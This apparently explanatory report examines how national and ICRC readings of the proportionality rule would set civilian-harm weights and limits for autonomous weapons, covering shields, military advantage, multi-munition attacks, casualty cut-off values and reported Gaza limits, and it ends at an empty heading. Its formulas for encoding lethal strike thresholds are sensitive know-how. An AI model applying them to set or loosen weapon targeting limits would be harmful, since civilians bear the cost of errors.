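An attacker may not target wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, or military medics and chaplains doing their work. But these people are not civilians, and the proportionality rule in AP I lists only civilian deaths and injuries.

The US manual relies on that wording. It states that the rule "generally does not require consideration of military personnel and objects", including the wounded, medical staff and military hospitals, and that letting their presence prevent attacks would be impractical in combat. The July 2023 revision kept this passage, according to Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual*. The manual does require feasible precautions for these people. An American commander might therefore have to choose a smaller bomb to spare a field hospital, but would not have to cancel the attack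 because too many patients would die.

The ICRC calls it "untenable" to exclude wounded soldiers and military medical staff from the proportionality assessment. It argues that a duty to respect and protect the wounded means little if an attacker can ignore their deaths. Military hospitals do not meet the definition of a military objective, so in its view they are civilian objects for this purpose. Under the exclusion, an attacker would have to count the death of a civilian nurse but not that of a military nurse doing the same work. The ICRC therefore concludes in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention that attackers must take wounded soldiers near a target into account.

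State practice does not settle whether harm to protected members of the armed forces counts. The Australian and New Zealand manuals refer to harm to "protected persons and objects", a phrase broad enough to include the wounded, and Lederman also cites the Canadian manual and France's defence code. Yoram Dinstein, a leading Israeli scholar, excludes protected members of the armed forces. The legal scholar Jann Kleffner would include them based on general principles, though he accepts that neither treaty nor custom clearly includes them. Neither the British nor the Israeli government appears to have published a clear position.

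American practice may also be more protective than the manual. Lederman points out that the US military's 2009 method for estimating collateral damage applies the proportionality rule to "noncombatants", a term it defines to include military medical staff, chaplains, prisoners of war and the wounded. Engineers who built a weapon's harm model from that method would give these people a weight of 1, while those who used the manual could give them a weight of zero.

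Mental harm raises a similar problem, because AP I mentions "injury" without specifying whether it must be physical. Gisel lists mental harm among the kinds of harm whose relevance may be controversial. American doctrine excludes emotional harm to the families of dead enemy fighters as too remote, but this exclusion does not settle whether a civilian's trauma from surviving a strike counts. The British and Israeli governments do not appear to have addressed the question. Trauma has zero weight in a model that predicts only deaths and physical wounds.

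### What a weapon can know about the people near a target

The table shows the weight each reading would probably give to a death. Most entries are inferences because none of these documents uses numbers.

| Group | United States | United Kingdom | Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in military objectives | 1, or a discount | Probably 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unwilling shields | 1 | 1, or a discount | Probably 1 | 1 |
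| Voluntary shields | A discount, or 0 if they take a direct part | 1 or a discount, or 0 if they take a direct part | 0 | 1, or 0 if they physically block the attack |
| Wounded soldiers and military medical staff | Generally 0 | No clear position | No clear position | 1 |

To apply different weights, a weapon would have to identify which group each person belongs to. Suppose its camera detects ten people on the roof of a command post. Guards may have locked the door behind them, they may live upstairs and know nothing about the post, or they may have answered an appeal for volunteers. Dill notes that attackers would need to know both that people are there by choice and that they intend to protect the target. A camera cannot show this, so evidence of their intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as an intercepted order, and it would rarely cover everyone on the roof.

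Dunlap agrees that soldiers cannot judge in battle whether a human shield is voluntary, but concludes that the law should judge shields by what they do rather than what they want. According to Haque, some experts draw the opposite conclusion and would presume that a shield is involuntary unless there is decisive evidence otherwise. The choice between these defaults would determine how an autonomous weapon treated shields in almost every case.

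The ICRC's reading implies a default weight of 1. Israel's does too. Its Supreme Court gives proven volunteers no weight, but it puts a heavy burden of proof on the army before it may treat a civilian as taking part. The United Kingdom is bound by AP I's rule that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. If it allows any discount, that discount depends on the enemy's conduct, so the weapon's users would need to know whether the enemy had put the civilians at risk. Without evidence that it had, the British default should also be 1.

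The American default for people of unknown status has probably changed. Haque argued in 2016 that the manual could not support a presumption against voluntary shielding, because at the time it denied any presumption of civilian status. Since 2023 commanders have had to presume that people are protected, so a weapon should not give unidentified people on a roof a weight of zero. But the presumption covers only whether they are civilians. A weapon could still give less weight to civilians who may be voluntary shields, and the manual has no default for whether shielding is voluntary.

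A presumption of civilian status prevents a designer from avoiding the choice by averaging. If intelligence suggested a 40 per cent chance that the ten people were volunteers, and volunteers had a weight of zero, averaging would count each person as 0.6, for a total of six. Under the presumption, all ten count in full unless the evidence is strong enough to overcome it.

A lower weight for workers would be easier to program, because a person's location suggests whether they are a worker. Planners could mark a munitions factory on the weapon's map and apply the lower weight to everyone inside. But that would include delivery drivers and forced labourers, who did not make the choice that O'Connor relied on.

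A map can also show a field hospital, but not a wounded soldier in a trench, and a sensor may be unable to tell that soldier from one taking cover. A weapon cleared to attack the trench could give the wounded a weight of 1 only if someone had reported them there.

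## What counts as military advantage

An autonomous weapon may strike only if the expected civilian harm is within the limit *L*(*A*), which rises with the military advantage *A* that the attacker anticipates. A state that counts more gains as military advantage therefore allows more civilian harm at every target, even if it counts that harm in full. National readings differ on how soon and how certain a gain must be, whether to measure it for one strike or a whole operation, and whether the safety of the attacker's own troops adds to it.

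### How close and how certain the gain must be

AP I requires the advantage to be "concrete and direct", but Gisel reports that the delegations that drafted it had no shared understanding of those words. Under the strict reading in the ICRC's 1987 commentary, the advantage must be "substantial and relatively close", so attackers should disregard advantages that are barely perceptible or that appear only in the long term. The commentary also limits military advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening the enemy's armed forces. The ICRC uses the same "substantial and relatively close" test for autonomous weapons.

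Under the British manual, the gain must be "identifiable and quantifiable" and must flow directly from the attack. A "pious hope" of improving the military situation in the long term is not enough. The manual is close to the ICRC's reading on timing but, unlike the ICRC, does not require the gain to be substantial. The experts at the 2016 meeting in Quebec also thought a small advantage could be enough if the only expected harm was minor damage to property.

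Australia and New Zealand use looser wording. Both declared on joining AP I that the attacker must genuinely expect the attack to make a "relevant and proportional contribution" to its objective. The US manual has almost the same sentence and gives examples of such contributions, including denying the enemy the use of an object, improving the security of the attacking force and diverting the enemy's resources and attention. According to the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*, the manual does not require the gain to be immediate or tactical, and commanders may assess it "in the full context of the war strategy". Gisel cites a 2010 German decision, in a criminal investigation of two soldiers, for the opposite view that the advantage should be tactical.

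Israel does not appear to have published a definition of military advantage. Guy Keinan, then a captain in the Israeli army's international law department, gave a broad one in a 2015 talk published in the College of Europe's *Urban Warfare*. He would count anything that reasonably weakens the enemy's forces, reduces their ability to fight or softens the effects of their operations, as long as the gain is specific and foreseeable. His talk does not commit the government, but it is the clearest Israeli account among these sources.

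These differences matter less when the target is equipment. Suppose a weapon finds stored tanks that the enemy will not send to the front for three months. An American commander could count what those tanks would have done in later battles, while the ICRC's commentary seems to call for giving that later gain less weight. But several experts in Quebec considered destroying a weapon a direct gain even if the enemy would have used it only later, because the enemy loses it at once. Autonomous weapons now mostly attack equipment, so disagreement over the timing of the gain will probably change their behaviour less often than the other disputes about advantage.

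Experts find it harder to agree on how many causal steps may separate an attack from the advantage it brings. One expert proposed that a "direct" advantage must follow in a single step. Several others replied that armed forces have no such test and would resist one, and that it is enough if the attack itself brings about the advantage. For example, attacking a power station that supplies a command post may achieve little if the post has generators. One expert thought the generators reduced the advantage, and another thought they left no concrete and direct advantage.

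A gain also has to be likely. Some of the experts would combine its size with the chance of achieving it, which gives a simple formula:

*A* = *q* × *V*

Here *V* is the value of the gain if the strike succeeds, and *q* is the probability that it does. If there is an even chance that an enemy commander is inside a building, the attacker may count some of the value of killing that commander, but less than if the commander were certain to be there. The experts would give no weight to an extremely unlikely gain, however large, so a designer would also need to set a minimum value of *q*.

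### Gains that do not count

Lawyers widely agree that the advantage must be military, so political, economic and social gains do not count. Forcing the enemy to negotiate, disrupting government propaganda and lowering civilian morale are not military advantages. An attacker who bombs a power station may therefore count the loss of electricity to an army headquarters, but not the chance that a winter without heating will turn the population against the war.

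This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the American view that oil revenue can make a tanker a military objective. A weapon with tankers on its target list needs a value of *A* for each tanker. If depriving the enemy of revenue is a purely financial gain, that value is close to zero, and the weapon could hardly ever strike a tanker near civilians. To allow such strikes, American planners would presumably have to count the lost revenue as a military advantage because it would have paid for fighters and arms.

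Effects on the morale of enemy soldiers are more controversial. Some experts in Quebec would count them only at the tactical level, for example when a commander reasonably believes that a strike will make a particular unit surrender. The experts discussed a raid on a historic fort where 30 to 40 enemy soldiers were resting. The attackers expected about a dozen civilian casualties and knew they could not hold the fort for long, but hoped that capturing it would bring prestige and recruits. Most experts would not have counted the prestige. Some pointed out that for insurgents, showing that they can take a position from a stronger army may itself be a military gain.

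Several experts would also count the protection of civilians from enemy attack, since this is sometimes the whole purpose of a campaign. If it didn't count, it could be unlawful to stop a lone fighter on his way to a massacre when the strike might hurt a bystander, because the fighter himself may have almost no military value. A few experts doubted that protecting civilians is a military gain, and warned against weighing one side's civilians against the other's. Keinan would count it, and argues that when British forces shot down German bombers over London, they gained the safety of the people below as well as the destruction of the aircraft. A state that agrees would give its weapons a higher limit on civilian harm when the target is a rocket launcher aimed at a city than when it is one aimed at an empty field.

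Strikes can also harm the attacker's own campaign, for instance if civilian deaths lead local people to stop passing on intelligence. The experts had no doubt that commanders should consider this harm, but hesitated to make it part of the legal test. A designer could therefore treat it as a matter of policy and leave it out of *A*.

### The attack as a whole

Ten parties to AP I declared that they measure the advantage from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts. They are the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The US manual takes the same position. Denmark, Norway, Russia and China are not among the ten. The ICRC's 1987 commentary treats the declarations as redundant, since one can sensibly judge a concerted attack in many places only as a whole.

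The usual example is the Allied bombing of bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais, further up the French coast from Normandy, before the Normandy landings in 1944. These targets were useful to the German army, but the Allies bombed them mainly to make the Germans expect a landing there. Destroying a single bridge in the Pas de Calais gave little direct help to an army that planned to land elsewhere, but it had great value as part of the deception.

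The declarations do not specify how large "the whole" may be. N. Neuman, whom Gisel quotes, takes it to be the military campaign to which the attack belongs. Knut Dörmann of the ICRC, Yoram Dinstein and the legal scholar Kenneth Watkin reply that it must be an operation with defined limits. Their view is more convincing, because almost any civilian harm looks small beside winning a war. Under the American phrase "the full context of the war strategy", a commander can use the strategy just to judge what one bridge is worth, but the phrase alone does not rule out weighing civilian harm against victory in the whole war.

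Prosecutors at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went to the other extreme in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. They asked the judges to assess the advantage of each shelling and sniping incident separately. The judges did so for at least one incident, the shelling of a crowd of about 200 people, including soldiers and children, at a football tournament.

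A workable test for whether an attacker may consider several strikes together is whether the value of one depends on the others. Gillard proposes this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*, and Keinan reached much the same result in his College of Europe talk. Keinan's example is an enemy with two command centres, each able to replace the other. Destroying one achieves little, but destroying both leaves the enemy without a command centre, so an attacker who plans to hit both may consider the strikes together. Gillard and Keinan both say that an attacker who combines the gains must also combine the civilian harm. Keinan adds that an attacker who does not combine the gains need not add up the harm from separate attacks.

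Keinan applies the idea broadly. He argues that destroying one rocket store looks pointless if the enemy has many more, and clearing one house in a city looks unimportant by itself, so considering similar attacks together shows the value of each. Grouping attacks this way is sensible for a planned assault on one district. If the group included every rocket store in a long war, the approach would be hard to distinguish from measuring advantage over the whole campaign.

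### Twenty munitions and twenty radars

Each launch of an autonomous weapon that can strike several times raises the question of whether to assess the advantage of each strike separately or as part of a larger attack. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack. It allows users to assess a strike's advantage in the light of a larger attack only if the strikes are suitably related. Its main example is a set of strikes intended to destroy "a single, composite military objective". Strikes by loitering weapons on the radars of an air-defence system can qualify.

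In a hypothetical attack, a force launches 20 munitions at 20 radars, and the strikes are expected to kill an average of 0.5 civilians each. The state's limit for destroying a single radar is 0.2 expected civilian deaths, because neighbouring radars would cover most of the gap. Its limit for destroying the whole air-defence network is 15, because that would leave the airspace open to the attacker's aircraft.

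| What the attacker compares | Expected deaths | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike with the loss of one radar | 0.5 | 0.2 | Every munition holds fire |
| All 20 strikes with the loss of the network | 10 | 15 | Every munition may strike |
| One strike with the loss of the network | 0.5 | 15 | Every munition may strike, but the comparison is invalid |

Gillard and Keinan both reject the last comparison, which combines the gains but not the harm. Engineers could easily program this mistake. If they gave each munition the network's limit of 15, the munitions would still strike with five expected deaths at every radar, or 100 in total.

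The ICRC's approach could also produce a different result from adding everything up, because it still assesses each strike, though in the light of the whole. If all the radars contribute equally to the network, each strike's share of the limit is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 expected deaths, so a strike with 0.5 passes. But suppose that 19 radars stand in empty fields and the last is on the roof of a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill ten people. The total is still below 15, so a weapon that checks only the total would be allowed to strike the radar on the roof, while one with a limit of 0.75 per strike would not. The ICRC would object to using autonomous weapons near the flats in any case.

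Considering the strikes together does not always favour the attacker. If aircraft could get through safely once 12 radars were destroyed, the last eight strikes would be expected to kill four people for little further gain. The planner should then send only 12 munitions.

The combined gain also depends on enough munitions succeeding. If each has an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying its radar, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 will succeed is only about 1 per cent, but the chance that at least 15 will is about 80 per cent. Expected deaths would fall to eight if the failed munitions crashed harmlessly. Whether the operation is proportionate could therefore depend on whether the network collapses after losing 15 radars or only after losing all 20.

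Combining strikes can change whether harm counts as "expected". Below Gillard's EJIL: Talk! post, one commenter argued that attackers need to consider only the outcome they think likely. Adil Haque objected that this could permit an attack with a 49 per cent chance of grossly excessive harm. Suppose each strike on a radar has a one-in-ten chance of killing five people, again an average of 0.5 deaths per strike. On the commenter's reading, the expected harm is zero if each strike is judged alone, but ten deaths if 20 independent strikes are judged together, because the most likely result is that two of them kill five people each.

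The ICRC's test would probably not cover 20 munitions that patrol a road for two days and attack whatever tanks appear. Destroying one tank gives about the same military advantage whether or not another munition finds a second tank 30 kilometres away. A state that regarded wearing down the enemy's armoured forces as a single attack could give the munitions a shared limit on civilian deaths. If the first ten strikes harmed nobody, the next could then kill as many civilians as the shared limit allowed to destroy one tank beside a crowded market. A separate limit for each strike prevents this, and munitions that cannot communicate can still apply it.

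### Protecting the attacker's own forces

A commander can often reduce the danger to soldiers in ways that increase civilian harm, such as using a heavier bomb or staying further away. Risk to troops affects which precautions are feasible, but whether their safety also counts as part of the military advantage is a separate question. If it does, it raises *L*(*A*).

Australia and New Zealand declared that military advantage includes "the security of attacking forces". Canada's manual also includes it when discussing proportionality, and the US manual lists it among the possible goals of an attack. According to Gisel, such statements do not explain how much weight the security of attacking forces has. Gisel cites the British manual for the limit that attackers may have to accept more risk if the method safer for them would cause excessive civilian harm. It is unclear whether Britain also counts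 the safety of its troops as an advantage. Keinan would count troop safety, as long as the weight given to each soldier is reasonable, and gives the example of an attack whose only result is the rescue of a captured soldier. The ICRC does not appear to have published a position.

Most of the experts in Quebec distinguished between defending troops under fire and carrying out a planned operation. They would give more value to destroying a tank that is about to shoot at friendly soldiers than to destroying the same tank at rest. Many would not count the safety of troops taking part in a planned attack as military advantage, because those troops would be safest if the attack never took place. They also worried that a commander could justify more civilian deaths by sending more soldiers into danger. Some would make an exception for Australia, New Zealand and states that are not party to AP I,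 such as the United States and Israel.

A few experts would count the safety of the attacker's forces as part of the military advantage in every operation, with a weight that depends on the context. Even one of these experts would limit its use. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft flew high to avoid Serbian air defences. Suppose a target justifies at most five civilian deaths. A low-level attack would probably kill five civilians and endanger the pilot, while a high-level attack would keep the pilot safe but kill seven. This expert would not let the attacker add the pilot's safety to the value of the target to justify the two extra deaths.

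One expert would never count the safety of a state's own soldiers as military advantage. The expert argues that soldiers are lawful targets because of their status and accept risk as part of their work for the state, so the state may not shift that risk onto civilians.

The experts also considered a raid on a command post in a civilian building. Planners have ruled out guided bombs because the bombs would cause excessive harm, and have sent special forces instead. During the raid, the soldiers learn that the enemy is expecting them. Several experts said that this new danger did not make the bombs lawful, and nobody disagreed. Calling off the raid would save the soldiers with or without the bombs.

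### When the attacker risks only a machine

Most of the argument for counting force protection no longer applies if an autonomous weapon attacks alone. In the Kosovo example, a drone could fly low without endangering a pilot, so there would be no reason to discuss seven deaths instead of five. Australia and the United States could still include the security of their forces in the calculation, but with no soldiers at risk, that security would add nothing unless equipment counts too.

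The view that preserving equipment counts as a military advantage has some support. Neuman and Schmitt argue that an attack brings less advantage if the attacker loses equipment in it. One expert in Quebec would have counted preserving equipment, and keeping it out of enemy hands, when a force is defending a unit or base. Keinan also regards saving military resources as an advantage. But in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations, most of the experts refused to count maintaining the attacker's own forces and capabilities in a situation they examined.

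Any weight given to preserving a machine should be small. A loitering munition such as the Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so there is nothing to preserve. A reusable drone may have real military value if the force has few others, but its price alone is a financial matter. Counting cost could also weaken Article 57(3) of AP I, which requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians less. If a saved missile counts as an advantage, the attacker can argue that the target that is cheaper to attack offers a greater advantage and that the duty does not apply.

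A state might reply that it would have to send soldiers if it did not send the machine. The legal scholar Robin Geiss, whose work Gisel cites, considers this kind of advantage too hypothetical, because it exists only in comparison with a riskier attack that may never happen. The experts' answer about the raid likewise suggests that a disproportionate drone strike does not become lawful just because a ground assault would be dangerous.

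If a drone is protecting an infantry platoon, most of the experts' reasoning would still support a higher limit on civilian harm when it attacks a tank that is about to fire on the platoon. The drone would need to know where the soldiers are and recognize that they are in danger, or a commander could switch to the higher limit for a few minutes when they call for help. The reasoning doesn't support a higher limit when only the drone is under fire. Some experts described soldiers under fire as acting in self-defence, but a drone has no life to defend and can withdraw or be lost.

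Destroying the 20 radars would also protect the crews who fly over afterwards. That protection is part of why the network was worth 15 deaths in the example, so a planner who added it as a separate gain would count it twice.

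## When civilian harm is excessive

After estimating the civilian harm and judging the target's military value, a planner still has to compare the two. AP I and the American, British and Israeli manuals do not set the point at which the harm becomes excessive, but an autonomous weapon needs that point as its limit, *L*(*A*).

### Two quantities without a common unit

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal described civilian harm and military advantage as "unlike quantities and values". Noll (2013) argues in *Analogy at War* that weighing them requires a third element to which both can be related. Shoppers can compare apples with petrol by price, but international humanitarian law has no equivalent for comparing lives with radars.

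Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a professor of public policy at the Hebrew University, describes the missing piece in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* as a coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. In symbols:

*L*(*A*) = *k* × *A*

Suppose two officers both score an enemy command post at 10 and expect an attack on it to kill eight civilians, but they use different values of *k*. One uses 0.5, which gives a limit of five deaths, and calls off the attack. The other uses 1, which gives a limit of ten, and goes ahead.

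According to Gisel, one expert at the 2016 meeting in Quebec saw an exception when the purpose of an attack is to stop the enemy from killing civilians, because both sides of the comparison then consist of civilian lives. Even then, the law does not specify how many bystanders an attacker may kill to save ten other people.

### What the word "excessive" means

The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven reportedly suggested the word "excessive" at the conference that drafted AP I, when delegates were looking for an alternative to "proportionate", and they kept it without much discussion. Its ordinary meaning favours the attacker because, as van den Boogaard (2019) points out in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, harm that equals the advantage, or even slightly outweighs it, is not "excessive" in everyday language. Van den Boogaard would interpret the word in a way that gives civilians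 more protection. Some of the experts in Quebec also preferred a protective reading, because the rule exists to protect civilians. Yoram Dinstein's reading is more favourable to the attacker, since he takes "excessive" to mean that the disproportion "is not in doubt".

Military manuals offer little help because most of their examples are obvious. Under Canada's manual, bombing a refugee camp is disproportionate if its only military value is that the refugees knit socks for soldiers. An air strike on an ammunition dump is acceptable even if a farmer is ploughing the field next to it. The British manual gives a harder example of a proportionate attack, a strike on a munitions factory in which the only incidental harm is the death of the civilian workers, but it does not specify how many workers.

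Van den Boogaard suggests grading both harm and advantage on a five-step scale from marginal to massive and comparing them in a grid. Harm is excessive if it is massive and the advantage is minor, but not if it is minor and the advantage is massive. Between these extremes, reasonable commanders may reach different answers without breaking the law. Van den Boogaard would also bar any attack that offers only a marginal advantage, so *L*(*A*) would not be a straight line.

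According to the experts in Quebec, some armed forces have used similar grids for years, sometimes with numbers instead of words. J. Wright, whom van den Boogaard quotes, proposes that two to four expected civilian casualties might count as moderate and five or more as substantial.

Where reasonable people can disagree about whether civilian harm is excessive, a human commander can decide case by case, but an autonomous weapon needs a fixed threshold. One state could set that threshold at the cautious end of the reasonable range and another at the permissive end, and on van den Boogaard's account both would be complying with the same rule.

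### Whether there is a ceiling

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on AP I rejects the idea that a very important advantage can justify very high civilian losses. It concludes that "incidental losses and damages should never be extensive". This amounts to a ceiling, *C*, that applies however valuable the target is:

*L*(*A*) = the smaller of *k* × *A* and *C*

The commentary gives no figure for *C*. Dinstein replies that the commentary confuses "extensive" with "excessive", and that an attack on an important naval shipyard could be lawful even with a great many civilian workers inside. The HPCR Manual, a guide to the law of air and missile warfare, also says that extensive harm can be lawful if the advantage is high enough.

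The treaty's wording supports the critics, since it ties the permitted harm to the advantage and includes no maximum. The limited state practice also supports them. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. Germany's federal prosecutor decided the following year that the attack would not have been disproportionate even if the colonel had expected dozens of civilian deaths, because destroying the tankers and killing senior Taliban would greatly reduce the risk of enemy attacks.

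In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court gave the example of a sniper on a porch. Soldiers may shoot at him even if a civilian nearby may be hurt, but they may not bomb the building from the air if scores of residents and passers-by would be harmed. The court compared the harm with the value of stopping one sniper, so the example does not show whether the court would accept an upper limit on civilian harm for a more valuable target. The American and British manuals contain no such limit.

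A ceiling would matter only for targets of exceptional value, such as an enemy's supreme headquarters. For a weapon that attacks radars or tanks, *k* × *A* would nearly always be below the ceiling.

### "Clearly excessive" and "overall" in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute's test for a war crime differs from the rule in AP I in four ways. The harm must be "clearly" excessive. The attacker must launch the attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause such harm, whereas AP I requires only that the attacker may expect it. The harm is weighed against the "overall" military advantage, which need not be close to the target in time or place under the court's official definition of the crime. The Statute also covers severe damage to the natural environment.

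The ICRC told the conference that adopted the Statute in 1998 that the words "clearly" and "overall" did not change existing law. The experts in Quebec agreed that "clearly" belongs only to criminal law, and that narrow interpretations by criminal courts should not affect the rule that binds armed forces. Van den Boogaard criticizes Dinstein for reading "excessive" as a disproportion that "is not in doubt", because that standard comes close to the criminal test.

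The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court applied the Statute's test to Israel's 2010 boarding of ships trying to reach Gaza, in which ten people died. The prosecutor's office concluded that the boarding was not a disproportionate attack. Israeli forces had probably regarded seizing the ships as "essential" to their blockade and expected some casualties, but not ten deaths.

The United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada and Australia are parties to the Rome Statute, while the United States and Israel are not. "Clearly excessive" would not be a safe basis for a weapon's limit in any of these states. Suppose that more than four civilian deaths would be excessive for a certain target and more than eight would be clearly excessive. A weapon with a limit of eight would carry out strikes expected to kill five to eight civilians. Those strikes would be unlawful, although a court might be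 unable to convict anyone for them.

### The reasonable military commander

The committee that reviewed the NATO bombing proposed asking whether a "reasonable military commander" would find the civilian harm excessive. It accepted that commanders with different doctrines, combat experience and national histories might disagree in close cases, but expected many of them to agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. The judges in the Galić case similarly asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected.

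Critics have objected to using a military commander as the standard. The German lawyer Michael Bothe found it unsatisfactory unless the commander is defined "in more civilian terms". One expert in Quebec would have dropped the reference to a commander because it comes from criminal law. Several others wanted to keep it because the person who has to decide has military training. The experts also disagreed about whether the standard is subjective, and some suggested that it is more objective for states than for individuals on trial.

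Courts have seldom applied the standard to a close case. In Galić, the judges found that shelling a crowd at a football tournament would cause clearly excessive harm, even though they did not know how many soldiers were in the crowd. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the judges considered artillery fire at the apartment of Milan Martić, a Serb leader. The fire had only a slight chance of hitting Martić, and the judges held that the risk to civilians was excessive. The appeals judges overturned the judgment and criticized the trial judges for not concretely assessing the military advantage.

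Whether "reasonable" can mean something different in each army matters a great deal for national settings. Some of the experts in Quebec thought it could not, because if an army's own culture set its legal standard, an army that had always taken care to spare civilians would be held to a stricter rule than one that had always disregarded them. That objection is legally convincing, but in practice, other experts had put the same hypothetical case to different armed forces and received "radically different answers".

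### Casualty cut-off values

A casualty cut-off value is a limit set by policy, not by law. The experts in Quebec noted that several armed forces had used such values, usually with an exception for troops under fire. They also noted that in recent conflicts the values had fallen from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero.

The best-documented values are American. Drinkall takes the figures for 2003 and 2008 from the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who relied on leaked documents and testimony. The figure for Afghanistan in 2017 comes from a Los Angeles Times opinion article (2017), and USA Today reported the one for Iraq and Syria.

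| Operation | Expected civilian deaths | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | The defense secretary or the president had to approve |
| Afghanistan, 2008 | 35 | Strikes in towns needed approval as high as the defense secretary |
| Libya, 2011 (NATO) | 0 | NATO planned for no civilian deaths or injuries |
| Iraq and Syria, 2016 | Up to 10 in some areas | Commanders could accept this risk |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 | Commanders could not accept an expected death |

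Requiring high-level approval did not always limit strikes much. Commanders in the Iraq war asked at least fifty times for clearance to risk 30 or more civilian lives and were never refused, according to Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, which draws on a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn. Van den Boogaard notes that the strikes meant to kill Saddam Hussein killed only civilians, and that the attackers knew their information was very unreliable.

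Political considerations affected the numbers during these years, although the law of proportionality did not change. The Los Angeles Times article attributes the zero for Afghanistan to the damage civilian deaths did to relations with the Afghan government. In 2013 the White House promised that strikes on terrorists would require "near-certainty" of no civilian harm, but it did not apply that standard to the bombing of Islamic State, according to Dilanian's *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* (2014). Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) links a further loosening of the rules to a new strategy of recapturing Ramadi and pressuring Raqqa.

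The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, and the change attracted little attention, according to Defense Daily. Officials and campaigners later discussed whether to bring it back or replace it with a non-numerical scale. The department does not appear to have published a replacement. The British government does not appear to have published a cut-off value, and neither it nor the ICRC has proposed a numerical definition of "excessive".

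Killing 29 civilians to hit one rifleman would have been grossly disproportionate in 2003, although 29 was below the American cut-off for requiring higher approval. Some experts in Quebec also pointed out that strikes above such a cut-off need this approval even when the target is so important that the harm is plainly not excessive.

In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former official said the cut-off value determined which level of commander had to approve a strike. But if engineers copied that value into an autonomous weapon as its limit on civilian harm, every strike below it would go ahead without anyone weighing the harm against the military advantage. A cut-off value is safer as an extra condition, which can stop a strike that has passed the proportionality test but cannot authorize one that has failed it.

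### The limits reported for Gaza

Israel has not published the limits it has used in Gaza since October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter. The officers said the army had several times authorized more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander.

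The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The newspaper found that in earlier Gaza wars, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt, and could only rarely risk ten or more. It also reported that in November 2023 the army halved the 20-civilian limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters.

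In response to +972's reporting, the Israeli army said that its procedures require an assessment of advantage and harm for each target, and that it does not attack when it expects excessive harm. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had followed the law throughout. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, argues that nobody can assess Israel's conduct without considering Hamas's use of human shields.

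The reported figures, like the American ones, are limits on what officers could authorize, and Israel has not presented them as its reading of "excessive". They do not prove that any particular strike was disproportionate. But if officers accepted 20 civilian deaths for any junior fighter, without asking what killing that fighter would achieve, they were not applying the legal test. The army denied this in its reply.

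The Israeli limit of 20 is lower than the American 30 of 2003, but it reportedly covered ordinary fighters, whereas the fifty American strikes that Business Insider describes were aimed at "high-value targets". The lower number therefore does not make the Israeli policy stricter. Drinkall also warns that cut-off values depend on the place, period and mission, so comparing the numbers alone cannot show a change in moral principle.

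### Experiments with experts, officers and the public

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), a study in the European Journal of International Law, tested whether people who understand the proportionality rule agree about how to apply it. The participants were 289 academics in law or moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much collateral damage to civilians would be legitimate.

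The researchers checked whether people within a group gave similar answers, whether answers responded to the facts that ought to matter, and whether irrelevant influences could bias them. The academics and officers did well at responding to the relevant facts, which showed that they understood the principle in the abstract, while the public did not. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. In terms of the formula, the experts knew that *L*(*A*) should rise with *A* but did not share a value of *k*.

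The Israel Democracy Institute reports a large divide between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the limits reported for Gaza three years later. The officers were answering hypothetical survey questions, whereas the high command issued the order of 7 October on the day of a massacre. A survey of a country's officers is therefore poor evidence of the limit its government will set in a war.

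The study may also exaggerate how much commanders disagree in practice. A real headquarters has lawyers, damage estimates and shared training, which the experts in Quebec considered essential to reaching consistent decisions. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the results that the law should focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and its investigations afterwards. This is sensible for human commanders but less useful for an engineer or officer who has to choose a limit months before anybody knows the target, and who is therefore in much the same position as someone answering the survey.

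Three of the researchers later argued in *In Bello Proportionality* that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. The doubt is strongest where advisers would have to supply a number, because experts who cannot agree on a limit may still agree that one attack is worse than another.

A separate survey, *Not Just a War Theory*, found more respect for proportionality among the American public. Respondents were less willing to kill foreign civilians when destroying the target would bring a smaller advantage. But they favoured the safety of American soldiers, and they accepted more deaths among civilians described as sympathetic to the enemy. Nothing in the law supports treating those civilians differently, and the experts in Quebec generally held that "a life is a life", whoever the civilian supports.

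### Language models

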